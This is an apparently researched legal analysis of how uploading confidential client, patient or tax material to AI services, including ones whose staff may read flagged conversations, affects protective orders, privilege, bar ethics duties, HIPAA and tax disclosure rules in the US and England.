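Work-product protection does not entitle a litigant to upload an opponent's documents to an AI tool. A protective order limits how parties may use or share material they exchange in a lawsuit, and V2X and Morgan both wanted theirs to cover AI.

V2X proposed limits on passing its information to other providers, a right to delete it, and a ban on using it for training. Morgan proposed that any AI tool operate in a "secure, closed-circuit environment". His draft also excluded services whose terms let the provider use uploads for training or "any internal human-in-the-loop review". The draft would therefore have barred the parties from putting confidential information into a service whose staff may read flagged chats.

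Dominguez Braswell thought Morgan's draft was too vague and offered too little protection, and that V2X had fitted its own draft to its existing contracts with AI providers. She wrote a different clause. A party may put confidential information into an AI service only under these conditions:

- The contract bars the provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model".
- The contract bars the provider from disclosing inputs to third parties, except where this is essential to delivering the service.
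- Any third party that receives inputs under that exception must accept obligations at least as protective as the order's.
- The contract gives the user the ability to remove or delete all the confidential information on request.
- The user keeps written documentation of these contractual protections.

The clause does not mention the provider's own staff, and its wording probably allows them to read a flagged chat, because an employee is not a third party and checking a chat for misuse is not training a model. The first condition more likely bans storage for training than all storage, since the right to delete would have almost no purpose if nothing could be stored. If the condition did ban all storage, reviewers would have little to read.

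The omission does not prove that Dominguez Braswell approved of human review. She rejected Morgan's draft because it protected too little, and did not separately discuss his ban on review. She also noted that the existing order prohibited disclosure "in any fashion", and that sending information to a provider that stores it for its own purposes might already violate that order. An opponent could argue that safety review is one of those purposes.

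Other parts of the clause restrict monitoring indirectly. Reviewers who work for an outside contractor are probably third parties. A provider would struggle to show that their work is essential to the service, since OpenAI offers approved customers its leading models without human review of their text. Reporting a user to the police is not essential to the service either. The clause's literal wording does not allow a provider to disclose information under a court order, although a judge would probably read that exception into it.

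Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement, so a customer may also be unable to exercise the right to delete. A provider that uses flagged chats to improve its classifiers might break the ban on improving "its model", if a classifier counts as a model. The clause therefore probably permits staff review but excludes many of the services that do it.

### Who can afford a compliant service

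Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her clause would keep the parties from using most, if not all, cheap or free mainstream AI services for confidential information. She told Morgan not to put such information into standard ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or similar platforms. Services that meet the clause's conditions may be available only through an organisation's purchasing process, or at a price a pro se litigant is unlikely to pay.

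She admitted that this disadvantages people without lawyers. She asked how they would keep up as large firms spend thousands of dollars on better and more secure AI. Morgan had made a similar complaint, because V2X's law firm had its own AI systems. To limit the harm, she warned both sides against marking too much material as confidential. Morgan could still use any AI tool for work that did not involve uploading confidential information.

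Some orders go further. In October 2025, the court in Warner's case barred the parties from uploading documents marked confidential to any AI platform, as Berman reported in *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* (2025). The order treats rich and poor litigants alike, but only because neither can upload these documents even to a secure enterprise service.

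The order in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* covers more documents but fewer tools. Smith's *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (2026) explains that the order bars open tools for all discovery material and requires closed, secure ones. Baker Donelson reports that the court was worried partly because nobody can practically retrieve data once a company has used it to train a model. Under the order, a pro se litigant cannot use an open tool even to summarise the opponent's non-confidential documents.

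### What litigants still have to disclose

Morgan kept the protection for his chats but had to name every AI platform he had used with V2X's confidential information. Dominguez Braswell left open whether a tool's name could ever reveal a litigant's strategy. Morgan had claimed that it did but had not explained how, and V2X needed the name to judge whether its information was at risk. With the name, V2X could also look up the provider's published terms on human review and storage.

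Dorfman required more in *Tate Group*, ordering the company to list all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT by the serial numbers that lawyers stamp on documents. Such a list can reveal which documents a party thought important, and National Law Review warns that it can also give the opponent evidence that the party breached a protective order. Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026) notes that Dorfman treated a possible breach as a separate question and did not decide it.

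Using AI during a lawsuit also does not by itself protect a litigant's chats. In *Fontainebleau*, a Miami Beach hotel was suing Shmuley Boteach, a rabbi and media personality, for defamation, and he claimed protection for all his communications with AI models. According to Crowell, the court required evidence for each document that he had prepared it because of litigation. Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats* reports that the hotel may obtain some of his chats about the hotel and its staff, because they could show whether he intended to harm it. A user who mixes legal preparation with angry remarks about an opponent may therefore have to hand over some of the chats.

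Testifying experts get less protection than the parties do. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, worked with a research assistant who used OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud to filter documents. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts Oreskes and her team used, because choosing which documents to read was part of her method.

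Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the order in November. He added that the prompts were part of the basis for the expert's opinions, and Rule 26 requires an expert's report to disclose that basis. The group has until December 18 to comply, but it told Shell in 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts.

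The same problem could arise in a civil suit over the poisoning. If a toxicologist who will testify uses a service with zero data retention, the provider's staff are less likely to read the prompts. But the toxicologist would have to keep a record of the prompts, because the court could order the toxicologist to disclose them and the provider would have no copy.

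## What bar ethics opinions require of lawyers who use monitored services

A lawyer who uploads a client's note can face discipline if the upload breaches the state's version of Rule 1.6, even if the note remains privileged. Bar associations publish advisory ethics opinions to help lawyers apply that rule, which is binding.

Bar ethics committees built their AI opinions on older ones about e-mail and cloud storage. One of those older opinions distinguished sharply between a computer scanning a client's message and a person reading it. Most of the AI opinions focus instead on whether the provider trains its model on client information. They therefore give lawyers little help with a service that does not train on that information but lets staff read flagged conversations.

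### Scanned e-mail

In the 2000s, some companies offered free or cheap e-mail paid for by advertising. Their computers searched each message for keywords and displayed matching ads beside it, so an e-mail about a trip might appear next to an ad for travel agents. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 820* (2008) allowed lawyers to use these services to e-mail clients.

The association's ethics committee started from its 1998 opinion, which let lawyers send client information by ordinary unencrypted e-mail because people reasonably expect e-mail to be as private as other telecommunications. The committee then asked whether scanning added any risk. Under the provider's published policies, only senders and recipients read the messages, so scanning did not reveal them to anyone else. The committee also rejected the objection that lawyers were letting the provider profit from client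 secrets, since litigation support companies profit from handling them too.

The committee would have reached the opposite conclusion "if the e-mails were reviewed by human beings", or if the provider reserved the right to disclose them to third parties without the sender's permission or a lawful court order. A lawyer would also have to reconsider using the service after learning that the provider used the scans for a purpose that, unlike advertising, put confidentiality at risk.

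AI safety monitoring raises problems under all of these limits. A safety scan can lead to an employee reading the message, whereas a keyword scan for advertising only leads to an ad. A provider that proactively refers a conversation to the police discloses it to a third party without a court order. If accepting a provider's terms counted as permission, the committee's condition would have no effect, because providers reserve their rights in those same terms.

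The opinion is not a strong precedent. The committee interpreted a professional code that New York has since replaced, and it did not explain how much human review would be too much. The committee may have been thinking of a provider whose staff routinely read messages, rather than one whose staff open a small share of flagged ones.

### Cloud storage and reasonable care

Two years later, a solo practitioner wanted to back up client files with an online storage company that used passwords and encryption. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 842* (2010) allowed this if the lawyer took reasonable care to keep the files confidential, which does not mean guaranteeing that nobody will ever get unauthorised access. The committee suggested four precautions:

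- Make sure the provider has an enforceable duty to keep the files confidential and secure, and will notify the lawyer if someone serves it with a legal demand for them.
- Investigate whether its security measures, policies and recovery methods are adequate.
- Use available technology to guard against foreseeable break-ins.
- Find out whether the provider can erase all copies or move them to another company.

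Lawyers must also recheck the service periodically. If they learn of a breach, they must find out whether it affected their clients' information, notify any affected clients, and stop using the service unless the provider fixes the problem. The committee also told lawyers to keep up with privilege law, in case a court decided that storing files online could waive privilege.

These precautions fit AI services only partly. A provider required to notify the firm of legal demands could voluntarily report a conversation to the police without telling the firm and still comply. An AI provider also has to process readable text, while a storage company can hold a backup without reading it. The committee cited its 2008 opinion on scanned e-mail but did not repeat the condition about human readers.

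It did repeat a 1998 warning that some information is so sensitive that it is reasonable to use only a means of communication the lawyer fully controls, and that a lawyer who is on notice of this must choose something more secure than unencrypted e-mail. An accused murderer's account of the night of the death is probably that sensitive.

Other states adopted the same test. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* cites opinions from Alabama, Iowa and Tennessee that let lawyers use cloud services if they take reasonable steps to protect client information. The ABA's Formal Opinion 477R (2017) lets lawyers send client information electronically if they take reasonable precautions. According to Curl and Kshirsagar, these precautions include investigating technology vendors and, where appropriate, discussing security risks with clients.

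The ABA's Formal Opinion 498 (2021) covers virtual practice, in which lawyers work outside a traditional office. Florida's bar later cited it to support the point that a lawyer's supervisory duties extend to non-lawyers outside the firm. Those duties are hard to apply to a safety reviewer, who answers to the AI provider and whose name the lawyer will probably never learn. In practice, the lawyer can supervise the reviewer only by choosing a contract that limits what the reviewer may see.

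### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The ABA applied these ideas to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The ABA's main concern about confidentiality was self-learning tools, which learn from what users type. Such a tool might repeat one client's information in an answer to somebody else. This could happen even if only one firm uses the tool, because a colleague working for a different client could receive the information.

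For this reason, the ABA requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer puts information about the representation into a self-learning tool. Some summaries state the requirement more broadly. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* describes the ABA as recommending consent before lawyers use client confidences in any generative AI tool. On the narrower reading, lawyers do not automatically need consent to use enterprise services that do not train on customers' text, but they still have to assess the risk that other people will see the information.

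A standard sentence in an engagement letter is not enough for consent. Under a passage that the Illinois ARDC quotes from the opinion, the lawyer must give the client their best judgment about why they are using the tool, and explain what kinds of information they will disclose, how others might use it against the client, and what the tool will contribute to the case. A general clause signed at the start of a case cannot convey this, because the lawyer may not yet know which tool would help or what the client will reveal. For the note about the poisoning, the lawyer would have to explain that a classifier might flag it, the provider's staff might read it, and the company might contact the police.

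The ABA also expects lawyers to read a tool's terms of use, privacy policy and related contracts to learn who has access to what they type, or to consult someone who has read them. A lawyer who does this properly will learn that people may review conversations. But the ABA's opinion does not treat safety review as a separate risk or explain what a lawyer should do on finding it in the terms.

### State and city opinions on AI

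According to *Legal ethics in the AI era* (Black, 2024), at least eight states had issued guidance on lawyers' use of AI by September 2024. The Alaska Bar Association later observed that the jurisdictions that had considered the subject reached similar conclusions. But they differ on when a lawyer needs the client's consent.

The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) is the most cautious. It recommends that lawyers get the client's informed consent before using any third-party AI program in a way that discloses confidential information, whether or not the program learns from that information. Consent is unnecessary if the firm runs its own AI and discloses nothing to outsiders. The opinion also tells lawyers to research a program's policies on data retention, data sharing and self-learning, and takes its checks on providers from New York's cloud opinion. It does not mention staff who read conversations,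 though a lawyer researching retention and sharing would probably learn about them.

Texas leaves more to the lawyer's judgment. *Opinion 705*, issued by the Texas Professional Ethics Committee in 2025, says a lawyer should be "reasonably satisfied" that a program will not reveal confidential information to others or allow its use to the client's disadvantage. A lawyer who is not satisfied should at least get the client's consent before entering confidential information. Texas lawyers may already give confidential papers to copying and cloud companies when the work reasonably requires it and they are confident that the company will keep the papers confidential. The committee suggests reviewing the program's terms of service and, if necessary, renegotiating them.

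Not having read a tool's terms is a poor defence for a Texas lawyer who didn't know that humans might review what he entered. The Texas rule forbids a lawyer to reveal information "knowingly", but the committee also requires lawyers to understand a tool reasonably well before using it for clients.

Oregon's committee divided AI into open models, which learn from what users enter, and closed models, which isolate it. The draft opinion in the Oregon State Bar's *Board of Governors Agenda* (2025) requires lawyers to get informed consent before putting client information into an open model, or else to remove or disguise sensitive details. NWSidebar's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025) reports that the bar issued the opinion and that it resembles the ABA's in scope and content.

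A service that does not train on conversations but lets staff read flagged ones does not fit clearly into either of Oregon's categories. It seems closed because it does not feed the text back into the model. But the committee also wants contracts for closed models to ensure that sensitive information is "neither exposed to, nor used by, any external systems or entities". Read literally, this would rule out any outside provider, since the provider's own system has to process the text. The wording more plausibly forbids the provider to pass information on, which leaves unclear whether its own staff may read the conversations.

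New York City's bar association made a similar distinction in Formal Opinion 2024-5. *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2024-5*, a summary by the legal software company Ezel, explains that the committee called a system open if it shares what users type with third parties. A lawyer needs the client's knowing consent to share client information with such a system. The committee relied on an earlier New York State opinion that let lawyers use cloud tools without reasonable protection only with the client's informed consent. Under the committee's definition, whether a monitored service is open depends largely on whether the provider's reviewers are third parties. The provider's employees may not be, but outside contractors more likely are, and the police certainly are.

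The same committee came closer to the question of human access in Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued in December 2025, which covers AI tools that record and summarise client meetings. 2Civility's *When AI Notetakers Enter Your Client Meetings* reports that lawyers must get informed consent before recording and must consider where the recording goes, how long the vendor keeps it, whether the vendor trains on it, and whether the vendor's access could support a waiver argument. 2Civility, which belongs to the Illinois Supreme Court's professionalism commission, advises lawyers to ask whether the vendor's staff can see the content.

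Recording also makes it harder to limit what the provider receives. A lawyer who writes a note can leave out a damaging remark before uploading it, but a recording tool sends the whole interview. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Is Your AI Meeting Assistant an Ethics Violation Waiting to Happen* (2026) adds that lawyers should find out whether they have a right to get the data deleted.

None of these opinions binds lawyers. Florida's opinion begins by stating that advisory opinions are not binding, and RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that grievance committees cannot base action on the opinion. The committees can still act on the underlying rule, and a lawyer who ignored the opinion might struggle to show reasonable efforts. Dent (2026) reports in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* that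 California's ethics committee updated its guidance on generative AI in spring 2026, and that the state bar took comments until May 4 on proposed changes to the professional rules. Those changes would bind California lawyers if adopted.

### The Illinois guide to abuse-monitoring logs

The Illinois ARDC addresses safety monitoring more directly than the ethics committees do. In its guide, the ARDC warns lawyers that abuse-monitoring logs may contain what they typed and that human moderators may read the logs. Because of the risk of storage and disclosure, the ARDC says that systems with this logging switched off are generally more appropriate for sensitive information.

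The guide also advises that lawyers generally should not send confidential information to a tool that may train on it. The Illinois ARDC cites a 2021 study in which researchers extracted personal details word for word from an early OpenAI model, even though only one document in the training data contained them. The study makes the risk look less remote than the New York City Bar Association's task force suggested, although a result from one early model is weak evidence about current ones. The guide treats zero data retention as ideal. Business tools that do not support it may be unsuitable for sensitive personal information, especially without the client's informed consent.

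The guide's checklist for reading a provider's terms, which the Illinois ARDC describes as neither mandatory nor exhaustive, covers these protections:

- Neither the model provider nor a software vendor may use customer data to develop or improve its services without explicit written consent.
- The provider may use customer data only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Zero data retention may narrow these purposes further.
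- The provider permanently deletes data within a reasonable time after the customer deletes it or closes the account, unless the law requires storage.
- If the data needs strict separation from other customers' data, the contract covers both the application and the model.
- If location matters, the contract specifies where the provider may process the data.
- If anonymity matters, requests sent to the model do not identify the client or the firm.
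- The provider complies with the privacy laws that apply to the data, the customer and the clients.
- The provider promises timely notice of a breach and specifies how it will respond.
- The provider follows recognised security and AI risk standards and can document this.
- The contract limits third parties' access, and the main provider binds them to its data obligations.
- The lawyer looks into extra agreements where needed, such as a data processing addendum or the contract that US health privacy law requires for medical records.

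The second item allows the provider to use client data to prevent abuse, so a contract could meet the whole checklist and still let a moderator read the note about the poisoning. The guide also prefers switching off the logs, which is consistent with the checklist only if lawyers treat the checklist as a minimum and ask for more in sensitive cases. The guide's method for choosing a tool, as 2Civility describes it, does begin by classifying how sensitive the information is.

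The checklist also omits notice of human review that the contract allows. It asks for notice of breaches, but a moderator who opens a flagged conversation under the contract has not committed one. The provider would not have to tell the firm, and without knowing about the review, the lawyer could not warn the client or prepare for a claim of waiver. The item on anonymity helps somewhat when a firm uses a vendor's software, since the model provider may not know which firm sent the text, but it does not remove the client's name from an uploaded note.

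The ARDC concedes that lawyers may become unable to switch off some AI features in the software they use. If clients therefore can't opt out or consent, it encourages lawyers to compensate by relying on enterprise safeguards. This advice is realistic about how software companies add AI to their products, but it is less demanding than Florida's.

### The poisoning note on three kinds of account

The defence lawyer could have uploaded the interview note to a consumer account, an enterprise account whose provider lets staff read flagged conversations, or an account with zero data retention where staff never see the text. The ethics committees did not consider this example, so the table's entries are inferences from their reasoning.

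| Guidance | Consumer account | Enterprise account with human review | Zero retention, no staff access to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State Bar Association, Opinion 820 | Probably not acceptable | Doubtful, because people may read the text | Probably acceptable |
| ABA Opinion 512 | Consent required if the provider trains on chats | Depends on the lawyer's assessment of who has access | Probably acceptable without consent |
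| The Florida Bar | Consent recommended | Consent recommended | Consent probably still recommended |
| Texas Professional Ethics Committee | Consent needed, since the lawyer could hardly be satisfied | Acceptable if the contract reasonably satisfies the lawyer | Acceptable if the lawyer has checked the terms |
| Oregon State Bar | Consent required if the provider trains on chats | Probably acceptable with a protective contract | Acceptable with a protective contract |
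| Illinois ARDC | Unsuitable if the provider may train on the note | Less suitable for sensitive information | Preferred, if the abuse logs are also off |

The consumer account is the easiest to judge. Switching off training weakens the main objection in the AI opinions, but the provider's staff can still read the note if it is flagged, and the provider can still report it. A Texas lawyer who knows this could hardly be reasonably satisfied that the service will not reveal the note to others.

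The enterprise account is harder, because it satisfies most of what the AI committees ask for but may still fail the 2008 test for e-mail. There is a good argument that the older test is too strict, since lawyers have long given client papers to copying services and litigation support companies whose employees may see them. But those employees are helping the lawyer, while a safety reviewer reads the note to decide whether the lawyer or client is dangerous, and may act against them. A better test would therefore depend on why the person is reading and what they may do afterwards. A provider would pass that test more easily if it bound its reviewers to secrecy and promised not to make referrals without a court order, but providers reserve wider rights than that.

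The factors for reasonable efforts under Rule 1.6 support the same conclusion. The note is highly sensitive, and a question about toxins is unusually likely to trigger a flag. Zero data retention would reduce the risk without making the model less useful for this task. If the firm can get it at a reasonable price, the lawyer would have trouble justifying an account with human review. A sole practitioner who cannot get it has a better excuse for using a service with weaker protections, but perhaps not for uploading this note.

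A lawyer cannot tell whether a zero-retention agreement protects confidentiality without reading its exceptions. OpenAI's standard zero-retention terms keep the text of the lawyer's questions from its staff, but Anthropic's let the company store flagged text. The law firm Steptoe recommends enterprise models with a "zero retention" or "no training" agreement, which implies that either is sufficient, but a promise not to train on the lawyer's text does not stop anyone from reading it.

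The lawyer could also ask the question without mentioning the client. The Texas committee accepts that lawyers can use AI for general research without revealing confidential information, so asking which toxins cause certain symptoms may not require the client's consent, whatever type of account the lawyer uses. Oregon's committee warns that a hypothetical can still identify the client if the facts are distinctive. A widely reported poisoning may be recognisable from the symptoms and the lawyer's name on the account.

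Removing the client's details could also make a safety reviewer more likely to misunderstand the conversation. The question about doses can still trigger the classifier, but the details that would show that a lawyer is preparing a defence may be gone. The lawyer can reduce that risk by stating the professional purpose without identifying the case, although providers have reason to distrust such statements.

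### Consent and clients' own use of AI

Consent protects the lawyer better than the client. A client who agrees to the upload cannot easily complain that the lawyer broke Rule 1.6. But the privilege belongs to the client, and agreeing that a company's staff may read the note makes it easier for the prosecution to argue that the client waived it. If the client had not agreed, the lawyer could argue that the client should not lose the privilege because of an upload they never approved. The opinions that recommend consent do not resolve this problem. A careful lawyer would ask the client to approve a service whose staff cannot read the text, and would record that the client intended the note to remain confidential.

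The opinions also give less guidance when clients use AI themselves. Curl and Kshirsagar point out that the ABA's opinions regulate lawyers, but the client used Claude in *Heppner*. They want bar associations to explain how lawyers can direct clients to use AI without losing privilege, and to make advising clients on their own use of AI part of a lawyer's duties.

New York City's opinion on recording tools requires a lawyer who knows or suspects that a client is using an AI tool to record a meeting to advise the client of the risks to confidentiality and privilege. 2Civility suggests using engagement letters to tell clients not to record conversations without first notifying the lawyer, who can then assess the tool. Lawyers could use the same letters to warn clients not to ask a chatbot about the case afterwards.

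Prospective clients may use a monitored service before a lawyer can warn them. Some firms use website chatbots to collect information from people seeking a lawyer. In February 2026, the Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026) extended the bar's earlier advice to AI agents that do this work autonomously. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that Oregon allows these agents under certain conditions, including that lawyers understand how the tools work.

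The Florida Bar had already warned that an overly welcoming chatbot might create a lawyer-client relationship without the lawyer's knowledge. It requires firms to tell visitors that they are talking to an AI program, but visitors do not learn from that notice that anyone else may read the conversation. If the person accused of the poisoning describes the evening to such a chatbot, the provider may flag the description before anyone at the firm sees it.

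## Doctors, therapists, tax advisers and lawyers outside the United States

Doctors in the United States need a special contract before they give an AI company any patient data, and tax preparers who disclose client data without permission can be committing a crime. English judges mainly consider whether information is still confidential. German law allows professionals to share secrets with service companies that have promised to keep them.

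### What a HIPAA agreement permits

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and its regulations restrict what US doctors, hospitals and health insurers may do with information that identifies a patient. A company that handles this information for them is a "business associate" and must first sign a business associate agreement. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this rule to cloud companies and says it can hold them directly liable for uses that neither the contract nor the law allows.

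The duty applies even if nobody reads the data. Bricker Graydon's *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services* explains that a cloud company that stores encrypted records without the key is still a business associate. A provider therefore needs an agreement to handle a doctor's text even if it cannot read it, although being unable to read a lawyer's text does reduce the risk to privilege.

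HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) limits the company to uses that the contract or the law allows. In general, the company may not do anything with the data that the hospital itself could not do. But an optional clause lets the company use patient data for its own "proper management and administration" or to meet its legal responsibilities. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) permits contracts to include this clause.

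The sample does not mention safety review. A provider could argue that checking its service for misuse is part of managing its business, like investigating a stolen password. A patient could reply that reading a medical record to decide whether someone is dangerous has little to do with running a company. The provider's argument is stronger when an employee reads only what is needed to rule out misuse, since a hospital may also check its own systems for abuse.

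The clause fits review by employees better than proactive referral to the police. Under the sample, the company may disclose data outside the business for management purposes only if the law requires the disclosure or the recipient gives reasonable assurances of confidentiality. Police who want to use a record as evidence are unlikely to give such assurances.

Providers can write broader terms. A November 2024 version of OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* allowed the company to use patient data to exercise its rights under the main contract, for its own management and administration, and as otherwise permitted by law. This wording was probably broad enough to cover safety review. But the addendum also defined OpenAI's zero-retention API as a service that does not log content for human review, so the product itself protected that API's customers more than the agreement's general wording did.

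### What the health products of 2026 promise

OpenAI now sets fairly clear limits on how it monitors API customers who have a business associate agreement. Its *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) requires these customers to have either zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring, both of which keep patient data out of logs for human review. OpenAI may keep the results of its automated screening indefinitely, but these contain only details such as the type of classifier, the date and a confidence score, not the text or any summary of it.

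If the scores suggest persistent or serious violations, OpenAI may suspend the customer's access or end the agreement. A poison-control centre that asks about lethal doses all day could therefore lose the service because of false flags. OpenAI would not have the conversations to check the flags, so the hospital would have to explain its use from its own records. OpenAI also makes customers responsible for monitoring their own users, which leaves hospital staff, who already work under HIPAA, to read the conversations.

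HIPAA does not require immediate deletion of patient data. According to OpenAI's guide *HIPAA-Eligible Endpoints* (2026), approved customers may use the listed API functions for patient data even when those functions store it. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT Enterprise conversations for the length of the contract unless the customer deletes them or sets a shorter period. The guide's promise about human review covers the API but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

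The guide also does not apply to ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for medical organisations. OpenAI advertises that it does not train on that product's customer data and that it offers retention controls, audit logs and a business associate agreement. None of those features determines whether OpenAI's staff may read a flagged chat, so a hospital would need to check its contract.

Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion. Anthropic's two-year limit on keeping flagged text applies to these customers too. Requests to use most features that the agreement does not cover return an error, which does not happen under the company's zero-retention arrangement.

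Hospitals can use Claude Fable with patient data, but Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* requires 30-day data retention for that model. A hospital cannot use the HIPAA-ready setup and zero retention in the same API organisation. Anthropic's published limits on human review are for customers who gave up zero retention, so a hospital that never had it should ask whether those limits apply to its data.

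The agreement may settle whether safety review is allowed. Spencer (2026), in *Before You Put PHI Into Claude*, reports that Anthropic's implementation guide permits the company to use limited customer content, including patient data, for trust and safety. Spencer was writing for BastionGPT, which sells a competing product, but he reviewed the guide and the agreement, which Anthropic does not publish openly. He also found that customers promise that anything they enter in breach of the guide is not patient data. If a therapist pasted session notes into the wrong feature, the notes would still be patient data, and the clinic would have broken its contract and possibly the law.

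No such agreement is available for the consumer versions of ChatGPT or Claude. A doctor who pastes an identifiable patient's history into one of them therefore breaches HIPAA even if no classifier flags the conversation. HIPAA normally doesn't protect symptoms that patients type in themselves, because it doesn't normally regulate a chatbot company that is not working for a doctor or insurer.

### The psychotherapist privilege

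HIPAA governs when doctors and their contractors may share patient information, but it does not stop a court from ordering them to produce it. For therapy, protection from such orders comes from a separate privilege, which the federal courts adopted in a case that arose from a police shooting in Illinois.

In 1991 police officer Mary Lu Redmond shot and killed a man while on duty, and later had about 50 counselling sessions with a licensed clinical social worker. The man's family sued and asked for the counsellor's notes. Redmond and the counsellor refused to hand them over, so the trial judge told the jury it could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's defence. The jury awarded the family $545,000.

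An appeals court overturned the verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). The justices voted 7 to 2 to protect confidential communications between patients and psychotherapists. According to RCFP's *High court creates federal patient-therapist privilege* (1996), the majority reasoned that therapy works only in "an atmosphere of confidence and trust". The courts would lose little evidence by excluding the notes, because patients who expected disclosure would not have spoken freely. All 50 states already had some form of the privilege.

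The Court also extended the privilege to licensed social workers, although Justice Antonin Scalia found that part of the reasoning even less persuasive than the rest. The Court refused to let judges weigh each patient's privacy against the need for evidence, because patients would then never know in advance whether their words were protected. This makes the privilege stronger than the protection for most other medical records. Federal courts generally do not recognise a privilege for conversations with an ordinary doctor, but many states do.

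Suppose the person accused of the poisoning sees a psychiatrist, who uses an AI service to turn session notes into a treatment record. The psychiatrist's clinic has a business associate agreement with the provider, so HIPAA allows the upload. The prosecution might still argue that the provider's access ended the privilege. *Jaffee* does not resolve that question. The treatise chapter *§ 40.03 Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege* notes that the Court declined to set out the privilege's full limits in its first case on the subject.

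The patient would have a better argument against waiver than most of the lawyers' clients discussed earlier, because federal law obliges the provider to protect the notes and the clinic did not rely only on a company's privacy policy. The Court also worried that even the possibility of disclosure could damage therapy, which is a reason not to let a clinic's choice of software remove the privilege. However, the reasoning in *Heppner* could support a waiver if the contract let the provider's staff read the notes and report them voluntarily. Human review is also a more serious intrusion here, because therapy notes often describe suicide, abuse or violence and are therefore likely to trigger classifiers. A therapist may sometimes have a duty to warn a potential victim, but unlike the reviewer, the therapist knows the patient.

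Someone who confides in a chatbot when no therapist is involved has a much weaker claim to privilege, because *Jaffee* protects communications with licensed professionals during treatment.

### Tax advice and tax returns

Section 7525 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which Congress added in 1998, gives clients of accountants and other authorised tax practitioners a limited version of attorney-client privilege. It protects communications about tax advice to the extent that they would be privileged if the adviser were a lawyer. The client can claim it only in non-criminal tax matters before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and in non-criminal federal tax cases where the United States is a party. It does not cover written communications that promote tax shelters, and courts have refused to extend it to the ordinary work of preparing a return.

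The section relies on the rules for lawyers, so how it applies to AI is also uncertain. If uploading a client's question to a monitored service would waive privilege for a lawyer, it would probably do so for an accountant. A taxpayer who asks a chatbot directly has not communicated with an authorised practitioner, so the section does not apply.

Because section 7525 does not apply in criminal cases, safety monitoring is more dangerous for accountants' clients than for lawyers' clients. Suppose an accountant describes a client's undisclosed foreign account to an AI service and asks how to correct past returns. A classifier for financial crime flags the conversation, and the provider reports it. If prosecutors bring charges, the client cannot rely on section 7525, even if the upload itself waived nothing. For this reason, a lawyer sometimes hires the accountant in a criminal investigation so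 that the client can rely on *Kovel* instead.

Section 7216, by contrast, makes it a misdemeanour for someone who prepares tax returns for a living to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's return information without authority, or to use it for anything other than preparing returns. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, with higher fines for certain cases of identity theft. The Treasury's regulations define disclosure as making the information known to any person in any manner, so uploading that information to an AI service is still covered even if the provider promises not to train on it.

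The regulations allow some disclosures without the client's consent. A preparer can share information with a contractor who supplies or maintains the software used for returns, but only what the contractor needs for that work. The preparer must also ensure that each person who will receive the information gets a written notice explaining sections 7216 and 6713 (a related civil penalty) and how they apply to that person. An accountant does not know who an AI provider's safety reviewer will be, and the provider is unlikely to give the reviewer such a notice on one accountant's behalf.

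Preparers generally need a client's consent to send return information to another preparer or service outside the United States, which could include reviewers working abroad. They also need consent before giving the information to an outside preparer who will make substantive decisions about how much tax the client owes. The regulations were written with human preparers in mind, but an AI service that determines whether an expense is deductible does similar work.

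An accountant could avoid most of these problems by getting written consent that names the recipient and the purpose of the disclosure, or by asking about the tax rule without giving the client's details. Using a service whose staff never see the text also helps, since there are no individual reviewers to notify. The accountant would still need an exception or consent, because the provider as a company receives the information.

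### English privilege and the Munir case

Legal professional privilege in English law has two branches. One covers confidential communications between lawyer and client for legal advice, and the other covers communications made mainly for litigation, including those with outsiders. Both depend on confidentiality, so uploading material to an AI tool can put privilege at risk, as Birketts explains.

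English courts are more willing than American ones to let a client share privileged material with one outsider under a promise of confidentiality and still withhold it from everyone else. In *B v Auckland District Law Society* (2003), a New Zealand law firm had given privileged papers to an investigator for a limited purpose. The Privy Council, a London court that still hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held that the firm had not lost the privilege for other purposes. English judges treat the Privy Council's rulings as highly persuasive.

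The Upper Tribunal took a much harsher view of ChatGPT in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which lawyers usually call *Munir* after the applicant in one of its two cases. The tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, was considering whether to report lawyers to their regulators for citing cases that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Tahir Mohammed, mentioned at the hearing that he had used ChatGPT to improve e-mails to clients and to summarise government decision letters.

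The judges observed that putting such documents into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them on the internet in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. They said a lawyer who does this should tell the regulator and consider consulting the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority. They thought closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot could summarise documents without these risks.

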